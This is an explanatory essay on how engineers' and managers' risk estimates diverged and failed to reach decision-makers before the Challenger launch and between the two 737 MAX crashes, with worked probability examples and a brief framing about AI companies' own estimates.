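# Conflicting risk estimates in the Challenger and 737 MAX decisions, and what they suggest about AI companies' internal estimates

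## The two decisions and the kinds of risk number involved

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Engineers had identified the component that would cause the loss before Challenger launched and before the second 737 MAX crashed, but the flights went ahead.

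Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, projected about 15 more fatal 737 MAX crashes over the life of the fleet if the flaw was not fixed. AI companies now face a similar task when they assess the harm their own models could cause.

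### Challenger

Challenger's last mission was the 25th of the shuttle program and the vehicle's tenth, according to NASA's *STS-51L*. It carried Francis Scobee, Michael Smith, Judith Resnik, Ellison Onizuka, Ronald McNair, Gregory Jarvis and Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher. Two solid-fuel boosters and the shuttle's own three engines powered the ascent. Morton Thiokol made the booster motors and supplied each one in four segments, which crews stacked at the launch site. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to the joint between the two lowest segments of the right-hand booster.

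Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around that joint, the second as a backup. A layer of putty shielded them from the burning propellant. At ignition, the pressure inside the motor was supposed to push the putty outward, compressing the air ahead of it, and that air would drive the first O-ring into the gap it had to close. But the same pressure also bent the joint, widening the gap at the first ring by as much as 0.029 inch within about six tenths of a second. To keep the joint sealed, the rubber had to spring back fast enough to follow the metal as it moved away.

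Cold rubber springs back slowly. In tests, a compressed O-ring at 75°F was five times as responsive as one at 30°F. The air temperature at launch was 36°F, 15 degrees lower than at any earlier launch, and the Commission estimated a temperature of about 28°F at the coldest point of the joint, close to where it failed. Cameras recorded puffs of smoke there within the first second. A flame appeared at about 58 seconds, the leak breached or weakened the external fuel tank, and the vehicle broke apart. Cold was only part of the cause, because the Commission blamed a design that was too sensitive to several factors, including temperature, the exact dimensions of the segments and the effects of reusing them.

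NASA approved launches at four levels. From lowest to highest, these were the contractors, who certified their own hardware; the project managers at NASA's field centers; Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program; and Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight. On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, objected. Thiokol's managers conferred off the call for about half an hour, then recommended launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither Aldrich nor Moore heard about the argument before Challenger flew the next morning.

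### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a recent version of an airliner first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some extreme situations, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. If the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

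MCAS's weak point was its reliance on one angle-of-attack sensor, so a single false reading could start a dive during ordinary flight. Pilots could counter the dive, but MCAS could then activate again. They had little chance to prepare, because Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the committee's Democratic staff.

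Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) recounts that Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on a single sensor.

In early November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to the airlines. In it, the FAA warned of "possible impact with terrain" and referred crews to procedures they already had, according to a hearing memorandum from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). Boeing was working on new software, which the FAA expected by July 2019. FAA staff prepared their projection of further crashes on 3 December 2018, and an internal panel, the Corrective Action Review Board, reviewed it eight days later. The aircraft kept flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more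 between the two crashes, bringing the world fleet to 387.

On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 from Addis Ababa to Nairobi reported a flight control problem shortly after takeoff, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. A false sensor reading had set off MCAS again. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022).

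Boeing was writing the fix, but the FAA had the power to ground the aircraft in the meantime. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's associate administrator for aviation safety, later agreed with House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff that the agency had decided the changes could wait.

### One defect, several numbers

A hypothetical airline has ten aircraft, each making 1,000 flights a year. All ten have a defect that causes a crash once in 100,000 flights on average. The defect will take six months to repair.

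The probability of a crash per flight, $p$, is 1 in 100,000, which is the number a passenger deciding whether to board would want. The expected number of crashes is $p$ times the number of flights, $N$. The airline will make 300,000 flights over 30 years, so it should expect three crashes if nobody repairs the defect. It will make 5,000 flights before the repair is ready, so the near-term risk is 0.05 expected crashes.

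An expected number is an average, so it differs from the chance that at least one crash happens, which is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

When the expected number of crashes is small, it nearly equals the chance of at least one crash. Here the chance of a crash before the repair is about 5 percent. Over 30 years, the expected number is three, while the chance of at least one crash is about 95 percent. If a vehicle has a 1 in 100 chance of loss on each flight, the expected number of losses in 100 flights is one, but the chance of no losses is more than one in three.

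A manager who hears "1 in 100,000" may well react differently from one who hears "three crashes," even though both figures describe the same defect. Neither is enough to decide what to do this month. The lifetime figure is good evidence that the airline must repair the defect at some point, since it estimates what would happen if nobody did. The decision about whether to keep flying until the repair arrives depends on the 5 percent figure.

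Readers therefore can't compare "1 in 100" with "15 crashes" without knowing the event, exposure and period each figure refers to. The table gives these details for both, along with two other figures from the same histories that are easy to confuse with them.

| Figure | Event | Exposure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, "1 in 100" | Loss of vehicle and crew from any cause | One flight | None; it applies to each flight |
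| 737 MAX, "15 crashes" | Fatal crash from one defect | A fleet of an estimated 4,800 aircraft | About 30 years without a software fix |
| 737 MAX, "1 in 100" | Pilots fail to react properly | One false activation of MCAS | None; it applies to each activation |
| Booster joints, "10 in 150" | Visible damage or leakage at a seal | One joint on one flight | The first 25 missions |

The second "1 in 100" was an assumption in the FAA's calculation. It is a conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has already happened, and is unrelated to the shuttle figure.

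The joint record from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident shows how much the choice of exposure, per joint or per flight, matters. Ten of 150 joints were damaged, or 1 in 15. But every flight carried six of these joints, and the ten damaged ones were spread across eight of 25 flights, so about one flight in three had a damaged joint. Both fractions are correct, but they measure damage, and only one of those eight flights ended in the loss of the shuttle.

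Both headline figures can be expressed as a risk per flight, given an assumption about how much the airliners fly. Suppose that each of 4,800 airliners makes 1,500 flights a year for 30 years. The fleet then makes 216 million flights, and 15 crashes come to about 1 in 14 million per flight. That risk is too small for any one passenger to notice, but it still amounts to 15 crashes across the fleet. By this measure, a shuttle flight at 1 in 100 was more than 100,000 times as dangerous as a 737 MAX flight. However, the shuttle figure covers every way of losing the vehicle, while the airliner figure covers a single fault, which adds to the ordinary risks of flying.

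In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that if management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. This restatement makes management's number much harder to believe, although it adds no information.

Converting a risk estimate from one form to another can also mislead. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff restated the FAA's projection as one fatal accident roughly every two years. That is correct as an average over 30 years, but only 387 of the 4,800 aircraft had been delivered by March 2019, so the same assumptions imply a lower rate in the early years and a higher one later. Estimating the risk of waiting until July 2019 required a separate calculation for those months.

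### Overridden, misread or never delivered

An organization can "ignore" an estimate or a warning before a loss in at least three ways, and these failures call for different remedies.

An override is a decision against an estimate or warning that the decision-maker has seen. Thiokol's managers made one on the night of 27 January, when they recommended launch after hearing their engineers' advice against it. An override is not misconduct in itself. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against launching, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide.

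A misreading is harder for outsiders to spot, because the number reaches the right person and the paperwork looks complete. Someone might take a crash rate averaged over 30 years as a measure of the risk in the next few months, or take a long run of safe flights as proof that a worn part still has a safety margin. Clearer units and a plain statement of what the number covers would help prevent such mistakes, but a new reporting channel would not.

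In the third case, the estimate never reaches the person deciding. Managers at Thiokol overrode their engineers' warning, and nobody passed it on to Moore and Aldrich at the top of NASA that night. Saying that "NASA ignored the engineers" conflates these two failures. The FAA case is less clear. The Corrective Action Review Board saw the crash projection, but House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff could not establish which of the agency's senior leaders knew of it, and the FAA declined to tell them.

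To tell which failure occurred, we first need to know whether the risk estimate existed when the decision was made. FAA staff had their projection 14 weeks before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off. Feynman assembled the famous contrast between shuttle risk estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 only after the accident, from interviews, testimony and NASA's own papers. Nobody on the call of 27 January was weighing those two numbers against each other. When participants asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he answered that he had no data to do it with. Some of Feynman's material did predate the accident, however. He quoted a NASA safety analysis for planetary missions that would carry a plutonium power supply, dated February 1985, nearly a year before Challenger's last flight.

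## How NASA's engineers and managers reached 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000

For Appendix F of the Commission's report, Feynman based the figure of 1 in 100 on a count of past rocket launches, a guess about the shuttle's main engines and a handful of figures that engineers gave him in person, rather than on a single calculation. He concluded that the chance of losing a shuttle was "of the order of a percent" and that it was difficult to be more accurate. Management's 1 in 100,000 is harder to trace. NASA officials used it for several different events, and when they explained it, they called it engineering judgment or a design objective.

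### A count of nearly 2,900 rockets

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges so that controllers could destroy it if it was falling toward a city. In a lecture at Caltech, Feynman (1987) retold Ullian's account of his argument with senior NASA officials, who wanted no charges because they thought the shuttle was too safe ever to fall on a city. Ullian pointed out that about one rocket in 25 had failed and used that rate to estimate the danger at about 1 in 100, whereas the officials put it at 1 in 100,000.

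Ullian had gone through the record of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, a little over 4 percent. This is an estimate from a reference class, a set of past cases from which an analyst takes a failure rate, and its accuracy depends on how closely those cases match the new one. Feynman thought the raw rate was too high for the shuttle because it included the first few flights of new designs, when engineers were still discovering their mistakes. He suggested 1 in 50 for mature rockets and thought a rate below 1 in 100 might be possible with special care in choosing and inspecting parts. He doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the day.

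Those adjustments are judgments, and Feynman did not show how he arrived at them. Another analyst might have stopped at 1 in 50 or gone on to 1 in 200. But to reach 1 in 100,000, an analyst would have to assume that the shuttle's boosters were 2,000 times as reliable as the mature rockets in the count.

The shuttle had two boosters, so Feynman noted that the failure rate per rocket has to be doubled to get the rate per flight. A rate of 1 in 50 per rocket becomes about 1 in 25 per flight, and 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 50. Taken at face value, the rocket record implied that booster failures alone would destroy the shuttle on more than 1 in 100 flights, unless each booster's failure rate was 1 in 200 or lower. But some of the 121 failures may have been ones that would not have killed a crew, such as a payload left in the wrong orbit. The count therefore supports little more precision than "of the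 order of a percent."

### The main engines

Feynman then looked at the shuttle's three liquid-fuel engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. He wanted to know whether the weaknesses behind the booster failure also affected the rest of the program.

The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so the total is equivalent to 500 missions by a single engine, with a failure rate of about 1 in 31. Most of that time must have come from test stands, since 25 flights with three engines add up to less than 40,000 seconds. But the engineers had been fixing faults as they went, and 13 of the 16 failures came in the first 125,000 seconds. The other three came in the second 125,000 seconds, the equivalent of 250 missions, for a rate of about 1 in 83.

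Feynman expected the improvement to continue. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise, which gives

$$\frac{1\ \text{failure}}{250{,}000\ \text{seconds}}\times 500\ \text{seconds per mission}=\frac{1}{500}$$

per engine per mission. This was kind to NASA, since one surprise would mean a failure rate only a sixth as high as the recent one.

With three engines, the chance that at least one fails is about 3 in 500. However, some failures would stay inside one engine, and the shuttle could abort its mission on the other two. Without trying to calculate the net effect, Feynman said that unknown faults ruled out an estimate below 1 in 500 per mission, and that known but unsolved faults added to the risk. His figure is therefore a lower limit, and he collected estimates from four other people or groups to compare with it.

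| Source of the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| Feynman | At least 1 in 500, from unknown faults alone |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The engine estimates don't divide between engineers and managers, though people usually retell the story that way. The estimate from Rocketdyne's engineers differed from NASA management's by a factor of 10 and from that of Marshall's engineers by a factor of 33. Rocketdyne's engineers presumably knew the engine better than anyone, and they also worked for the company that sold it. The outside consultant gave the highest estimate. Four estimates are too few to prove that a stake in the engine made people optimistic, but they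 show that not all the engineers gave high estimates of the risk.

Feynman gave a fuller account of the Marshall figure in his lecture. He had asked to meet a couple of engineers without managers present. The next morning he found managers there as well, and a 123-page book of slides that the staff had put together overnight. After two hours they had covered 20 pages, so to save time he asked whether engineers and managers disagreed about the engines as they had about the boosters. Lovingood, a middle manager who had trained as an engineer, said of course not.

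Feynman asked everyone to write down the chance that a flight would fail because of its engines. Three engineers gave answers in technical terms that amounted to about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it, and listed the studies and checks used to judge reliability. Feynman told him he had weaseled and pressed him for his actual confidence. Lovingood said 100 percent, then "minus epsilon," a mathematical term for a tiny amount. When Feynman asked what epsilon was, Lovingood said 1 in 100,000.

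Feynman was telling a funny story more than a year after the event, and his 1 in 200 doesn't quite match the 1 in 300 he had published in Appendix F. That difference is minor, since the manager's figure was hundreds of times lower. The small sample is a bigger limitation, because Feynman had asked only three engineers from one center and one manager. Perhaps the most useful detail is that Lovingood first said the risk had no number, and gave 1 in 100,000 only because Feynman insisted on one.

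### What counted as a failure

The engineers and managers could count different numbers of failures in the same test record. Feynman gave an example from the rules for certifying the engine's high-pressure fuel pump, whose turbine blades tended to crack.

NASA's original rule for certifying engines, apparently borrowed from the FAA, required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the certified time. Crews replaced major parts so often that NASA began applying the rule to parts instead of whole engines. The earliest blade cracks appeared after 1,375 seconds, adjusted to full power. Feynman thought the spirit of the rule called for a limit of half the shortest life seen in testing, which would be under 700 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds.

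People who objected to the 1,375-second limit were told that it was cautious because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, and half of that was 1,900. But two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them, and about two-thirds of the blade sets that ran beyond 1,375 seconds had cracks. Some later experiments produced cracks at 1,150 seconds.

The last step was to change the definition of failure. The FAA treated a crack as a failure, but NASA's defenders now proposed to count only a blade that had broken completely. By that standard, no engine had failed yet. Feynman allowed that this argument might be right, because if cracks always grew slowly, inspectors could find them between flights and replace the blades. But he doubted that anyone knew cracks always grew slowly. An estimate that starts from "no engine has failed" will be far lower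 than one that starts from cracked blades, even if both analysts do their arithmetic correctly.

Feynman recalled that engineers and managers communicated well in the teams that wrote the shuttle's flight software, and that these teams, unlike some others, had not let their standards slip. They checked each new line of code, then larger and larger sections, and then passed the result to a separate group that tried to make it fail. They took every error found at this last stage very seriously, and had found only about six. However, managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because the tests seemed unnecessary so late in the program.

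### Management's case

NASA's Johnson Space Center gave the fullest statement of the agency's official view in its 1985 safety analysis for plutonium-powered missions. In the passage Feynman quoted, the center argued that the old failure rates came from uncrewed rockets, whereas the shuttle carried people, so "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." It described a difference in philosophy, with uncrewed programs using numerical probabilities and crewed ones using engineering judgment.

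Johnson Space Center nevertheless produced numerical probabilities. *Program Promotion Can Distort Space Systems Engineering and Deny Risk* (Jones, 2019), a history by a NASA systems engineer, describes how the center went through worksheets that listed the ways each component could fail and gave each failure a probability level. The center entered 1 in 100,000 for a solid rocket booster failure.

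The failure record of old missiles may be a poor guide to the risk of a rocket that carries a crew. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, made this sensible argument to two House subcommittees in March 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*. He said that estimates from the historical record ignored advances in rocket design and the safety margins built into rockets for crewed flight. Feynman had accepted part of this argument when he moved from 1 in 25 toward 1 in 100. But he allowed roughly a fourfold improvement for experience and care, while NASA claimed an improvement of several thousandfold.

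Feynman asked whether the 1985 analysis, in calling the probability of success "necessarily very close to 1.0," meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also noticed that the analysis used history selectively, setting aside the historical failure rate but defending its approach with the words "Historically this extremely high degree of mission success." And if engineering judgment was to replace calculation, he wanted to know why the engineers' judgment was so far from management's.

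His other reply was statistical. A risk of 1 in 100,000 is too small to measure by flying, because the flights would almost certainly all succeed. The shuttle had made 24 flights without a loss before Challenger's last mission, and if the true risk was 1 in 100, a run like that had a 79 percent chance of happening:

$$(1-0.01)^{24} \approx 0.79.$$

If the risk was 1 in 100,000, the chance of 24 safe flights was nearly 100 percent. The safe flights therefore did very little to show which estimate was right. Near failures could do much more, because a vehicle with a 1 in 100,000 risk should rarely come close to disaster, yet NASA's flights had produced difficulties and close calls. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) cites a later analysis by Kaplan, who used Bayesian statistics, a method for updating a probability as evidence comes in. Kaplan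 found that the near misses before Challenger could have pointed to a much higher risk than NASA assumed.

Silveira's testimony comes close to answering Feynman's question about "is" and "ought," because it shows NASA treating a target as an estimate. He said NASA used engineering judgment to reach a "design objective" of one failure in 100,000 uses. An engineer can reasonably set such a target while believing that the hardware is still far from it. But Silveira added that the boosters were built to that safety level. Jones also quotes NASA's chief engineer as telling a hearing after the accident that 1 in 1,000 was probably a little pessimistic and that the risk "would be 10 to the minus 5," which is 1 in 100,000.

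That would help to explain why 1 in 100,000 turned up in so many places. Officials gave it to Ullian as the chance that the shuttle would fail. Lovingood gave it for the engines, and the Johnson report gave it for a booster. In February 1986, The Harvard Crimson's *Mass. Rep. Demands Explanation on Booster* reported it as NASA's estimate of the chance that an accident would breach the material holding the plutonium. These figures can't all be right, because if the boosters and the engines each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the shuttle, the total would be 2 in 100,000 even before counting the fuel tank, the heat shield or the landing.

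Analysts who added up the risks from individual parts got a total much higher than 1 in 100,000, even with NASA's own inputs. Paté-Cornell and Dillon describe small studies before the accident in which NASA required the analysts to treat its experts' opinions as data. The experts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight, without any formal analysis. The studies still put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew at one in several thousand.

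### The studies before the accident

NASA had heard much higher estimates of the booster risk well before 1986, because of the rules for nuclear payloads. It planned to launch Galileo, a Jupiter probe with a plutonium power supply, from a shuttle. The White House had to approve such launches and wanted to know the odds of a nuclear accident, so someone had to estimate how often a shuttle would fail.

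The contractor Wiggins carried out the first of these studies for NASA. According to Jones, it put the risk of losing a shuttle during launch between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Wiggins had also collected the record of solid-fuel boosters, which showed a failure rate of about 1 in 40, but the study didn't use that rate. Instead, NASA's sponsor for the study made an "engineering judgment" to assume 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, which is 25 to 250 times lower. A reader who saw only the final result would have thought it came from analysis, although its most important input was the client's assumption.

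The Air Force then paid for a review, which Teledyne Energy Systems delivered in 1983 using the work of two risk analysts, Weatherwax and Colglazier. The reviewers criticized the "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction" and said that the lower figures had "no quantitative justification at all." They went back to the historical record and found that a booster failure was the most likely of 14 failures that could destroy a shuttle.

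The reviewers' own estimate is less certain than their criticism, because sources report it differently. Jones gives it as "around one-in-a-hundred," while the Harvard Crimson, relaying a Boston Globe story, gave one booster failure in every 35 shuttle launches. Confusion between boosters and launches could explain some of the gap, but not all of it, since each launch used two boosters and 1 in 100 per booster is about 1 in 50 per launch. The Crimson also described the reviewers' estimate as about ten times NASA's official one, which would put NASA's at about 1 in 350. That matches none of the NASA figures, since 1 in 35 is nearly 30 times as high as 1 in 1,000 and almost 3,000 times as high as 1 in 100,000.

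The Air Force put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 35 per launch. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure is about 52 percent over the 25 launches NASA had made and about 94 percent over a hundred. Edward Markey, a congressman from Massachusetts, wrote to NASA after the accident that the Air Force estimate, if true, made a catastrophe "a virtual certainty," which was too strong for 25 launches.

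A third group, the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel, was still arguing with NASA about the risk when Challenger flew. The panel had members from NASA, the Energy Department and the Pentagon, and it advised the White House on launches with radioactive payloads. Its chairmen told Congress that they had put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000 and had raised the difference with NASA several times, the Los Angeles Times reported. Colonel John Joyce, the Pentagon's member, said they "couldn't stretch the historical data" as far as 1 in 100,000.

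Three professional risk analysts had based the panel's estimate of 1 in 1,000 on the record of 1,903 solid-rocket launches. That rate would mean about two failures in those launches, while the rate Ullian found would mean about 80. The analysts must have counted a much narrower kind of failure than Ullian did, or else assumed the shuttle was much safer than earlier rockets. The panel's estimate was a hundred times higher than NASA's but still much lower than Feynman's later estimate.

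### Why NASA stopped calculating

NASA's distrust of such numbers went back to the Apollo program, which first landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Early in Apollo, the team that chose the mission's overall design calculated that 30 astronauts would die before three came home safely, according to a participant whom Jones quotes. NASA also carried out a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident by combining the probabilities of the chains of events that could lead to it. The assessment put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back at less than 5 percent. NASA's administrator feared that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" if they became public, and the agency dropped the work.

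Jones's account relies on *The Space Shuttle* (Bell and Esch, 1989), a magazine article about NASA's approach to risk, and its details may not be fully reliable. NASA's guide to probabilistic risk assessment introduces the Apollo story with "Legend has it." The outline is fairly well supported, because Silveira told Congress that the Apollo estimates had been "so pessimistic that we threw away the study," but the 5 percent figure is less certain.

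Apollo went on to land six crews, so NASA's managers had some reason to think that the method was broken. Paté-Cornell and Dillon agree that the estimates were far too high and explain how that happened. Analysts were unsure how often each subsystem would fail, and instead of carrying that uncertainty through the calculation, they put in a cautiously high value for every one. This seems prudent for any single part. Over a whole spacecraft, the caution multiplies. Take an imaginary vehicle with 300 parts that must all work, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that everything works is

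$$0.999^{300} \approx 0.74.$$

If an analyst plays safe and enters 1 in 100 for each part, the answer becomes

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

The vehicle hasn't changed, but the estimate has gone from a decent chance of success to almost none.

Another reason for the mismatch, according to Jones, is that the frightening estimates helped prevent the losses they predicted. Engineers who expected to lose crews worked obsessively to avoid it, especially after a fire killed three astronauts in Apollo 1 during a launch pad test. This makes the Apollo estimates hard to judge, because they may have been bad predictions of what happened but fair descriptions of what would have happened at a less frightened organization. NASA's leaders took a simpler lesson from the success. Apollo's head of reliability and safety decided that "statistics don't count for anything" and that attention to design was what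 reduced risk.

The shuttle program inherited that attitude. Its main tool was failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask what would happen if each component failed. They kept a list of critical items, which were components that the designers could not eliminate and whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle. This is a good way to find weak points, but it doesn't measure how likely they are to fail, as Paté-Cornell and Dillon point out. Suppose that one critical part fails once in 100,000 flights, while another system has a main part and a backup that each fail once in 100. If the two fail independently, they will fail together once in 10,000 flights. But if whatever breaks the main part also breaks the backup half the time, they will fail together once in 200 flights. The system with the backup would then be 500 times more likely to fail than the critical part, even though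 it looks safer on a list of critical items.

NASA's engineers were also used to thinking in safety factors, such as designing a part to take twice the load they expected. A safety factor reduces risk, but nobody can work out a probability of failure from it alone, and a factor of two may correspond to a different probability in each system. Managers later applied the idea to damaged O-rings in a way Feynman thought made no sense.

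Paté-Cornell and Dillon argue that probabilistic risk assessment is most useful when a complete system has little history, because analysts can often find data on its parts. The objection that the shuttle was too new for statistics is therefore weaker than it seems. Within a few years of giving up the analysis, NASA staff were still casually quoting failure probabilities of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million per flight, with little to support them.

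Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, blames this retreat for the accident. He argues that designers who had faced the real risk would not have put the crew beside the rockets with no means of escape during launch. This is plausible but hard to test, because budget pressure also favored that design. The Wiggins study also fits his argument poorly, because NASA did get a risk analysis in that case and the sponsor replaced the most important part of it.

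### Feynman's two explanations

Feynman suggested two possible explanations for management's number. NASA might have been trying to protect its funding by assuring the government that the agency was perfect. Or the managers might have sincerely believed the number, which would mean an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers.

There is good evidence that NASA exaggerated to protect the shuttle's budget, although most of it concerns cost and schedule. Jones writes that James Fletcher, NASA's administrator when the agency was selling the program, initially promised 60 flights a year. NASA lowered this to 50 and still expected its staff to defend the figure. One remembered the feeling that if they "said the wrong thing" the shuttle "would be killed." Apollo had much stronger support in Congress and needed such promises less. NASA would also have been uncomfortable publishing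 an estimate of 1 in 100, but this doesn't show that anyone chose 1 in 100,000 knowing it was false.

In his lecture, Feynman combined the two explanations. Once the people at the top had exaggerated what the shuttle could do, he suggested, they no longer wanted to hear about problems from those below them, because it was easier to be "honest" with Congress if they didn't know. Exaggeration would then cause the failure of communication, which would lead to sincere belief. He presented this as a guess and admitted that many people had explained to him why it was wrong, though he couldn't remember their reasons.

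The dispute over nuclear payloads suggests that managers' ignorance of higher risk estimates explains at most part of the disagreement. Lovingood may not have known what the engineers beside him thought, and Feynman remembered their jaws dropping at his reply. But the review panel had repeatedly given NASA its higher estimate. Silveira knew of such estimates and rejected them, for reasons he gave to Congress even after the accident.

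When Challenger launched on 28 January 1986, the argument with the panel was unresolved and the panel had not yet written its report. The argument was about two later missions that would carry plutonium. Challenger carried none, so nobody had to estimate the probability of losing the shuttle before it could fly.

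## What risk information reached the Challenger launch decision

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers gave managers at Thiokol and Marshall a temperature limit, photographs of soot and the results of some bench tests, but no probability of failure. The managers above Marshall heard a different warning, about ice on the launch pad.

### The evening of 27 January

NASA had called off that day's launch because of crosswinds and was aiming for the next morning. At 2 p.m. its senior managers, including Moore and Aldrich, discussed how the forecast cold might affect the launch pad's drains and water systems, and asked everyone to call if a problem came up. Half an hour later, Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol's plant in Utah, gathered the engineers who knew the booster joints, and they were alarmed.

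Two Marshall managers understood the first call with Thiokol, at 5:45 p.m., differently. Judson Lovingood, who would later give Feynman the figure of 1 in 100,000, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay. His superior Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle projects office, thought it was only raising questions that needed looking into. According to the chronology of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Lovingood then phoned Reinartz to say that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted, and suggested alerting Aldrich. Reinartz later confirmed that he had decided not to alert Aldrich.

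Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida took part in the second call, which began at 8:45 p.m. Boisjoly's main evidence was a flight from January 1985, the coldest so far, with the O-rings at about 53°F. Hot gas had blown past the first O-ring in two joints and turned the grease behind it jet black. Boisjoly argued that colder rubber would be harder and take longer to seal, and that by then the joint might have opened too far for the backup ring to work. When someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had leaked too, Boisjoly replied that it had leaked much less.

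Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended not launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. By his own account, he may have added that such a rule could ground the shuttle until April. He also had some evidence from two tests at 30°F in which O-rings had sealed, though in a test device and not in a real joint. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

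The launch depended on Thiokol's managers when they left the call at about 10:30 p.m. Jerald Mason, the most senior, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over the case again, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with his photographs, and each stopped when he saw he wasn't persuading the managers. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then made the decision among themselves. Boisjoly recalled that no engineer had spoken in favor of launching.

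At 11 p.m. one of the four, Joe Kilminster, read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Marshall's managers had heard the original objection, but not that Thiokol's engineers still held it. Kilminster confirmed the recommendation in a fax that included some of the engineers' argument. In *Challenger*, a handout for statistics students, Cherry reprints the key lines: colder O-rings would be harder and take longer to seat, but the temperature data were not conclusive.

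Lund told the Commission that Thiokol normally had to show Marshall it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly at the hearing that he could never have proved that the seals would fail, because five of the six did not. Statisticians later estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure that morning at roughly one in eight. A launch with that risk would usually succeed, so no engineer could have proved that it would fail, even though the risk was far higher than anyone at NASA would knowingly have accepted.

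### How far the warning traveled

Nearly everyone who heard the argument worked for Thiokol or Marshall. The Commission asked those higher up and those who ran the launch site what they had known.

| Person | Position | What he had heard about the O-rings and the cold |
|---|---|---|
| Mulloy, Reinartz and Hardy | Marshall managers | The whole call, apart from Thiokol's private discussion |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall | Some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F, and Thiokol now recommended launch |
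| Arnold Aldrich | Manager of the shuttle program | Nothing |
| Jesse Moore | Associate administrator for space flight | Nothing |
| Gene Thomas | Launch director | Nothing |
| Richard Smith | Director of Kennedy Space Center | Nothing |

Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. to warn him that rough seas were driving off the ships that collected the spent boosters, so NASA might lose some parachutes. They didn't mention the argument about the O-rings that had just ended. Mulloy later told the Commission that the O-ring question belonged at his level, that Thiokol and Marshall had resolved it, and that launching would break no rule. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Commission, replied that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

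Thomas testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit. Lucas, who had known a little, said he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. Both spoke after seven people had died, so they may have overstated how firmly they would have opposed the launch. But Hardy had refused to launch against the contractor's advice before anyone knew the outcome, so it is plausible that others would have done the same.

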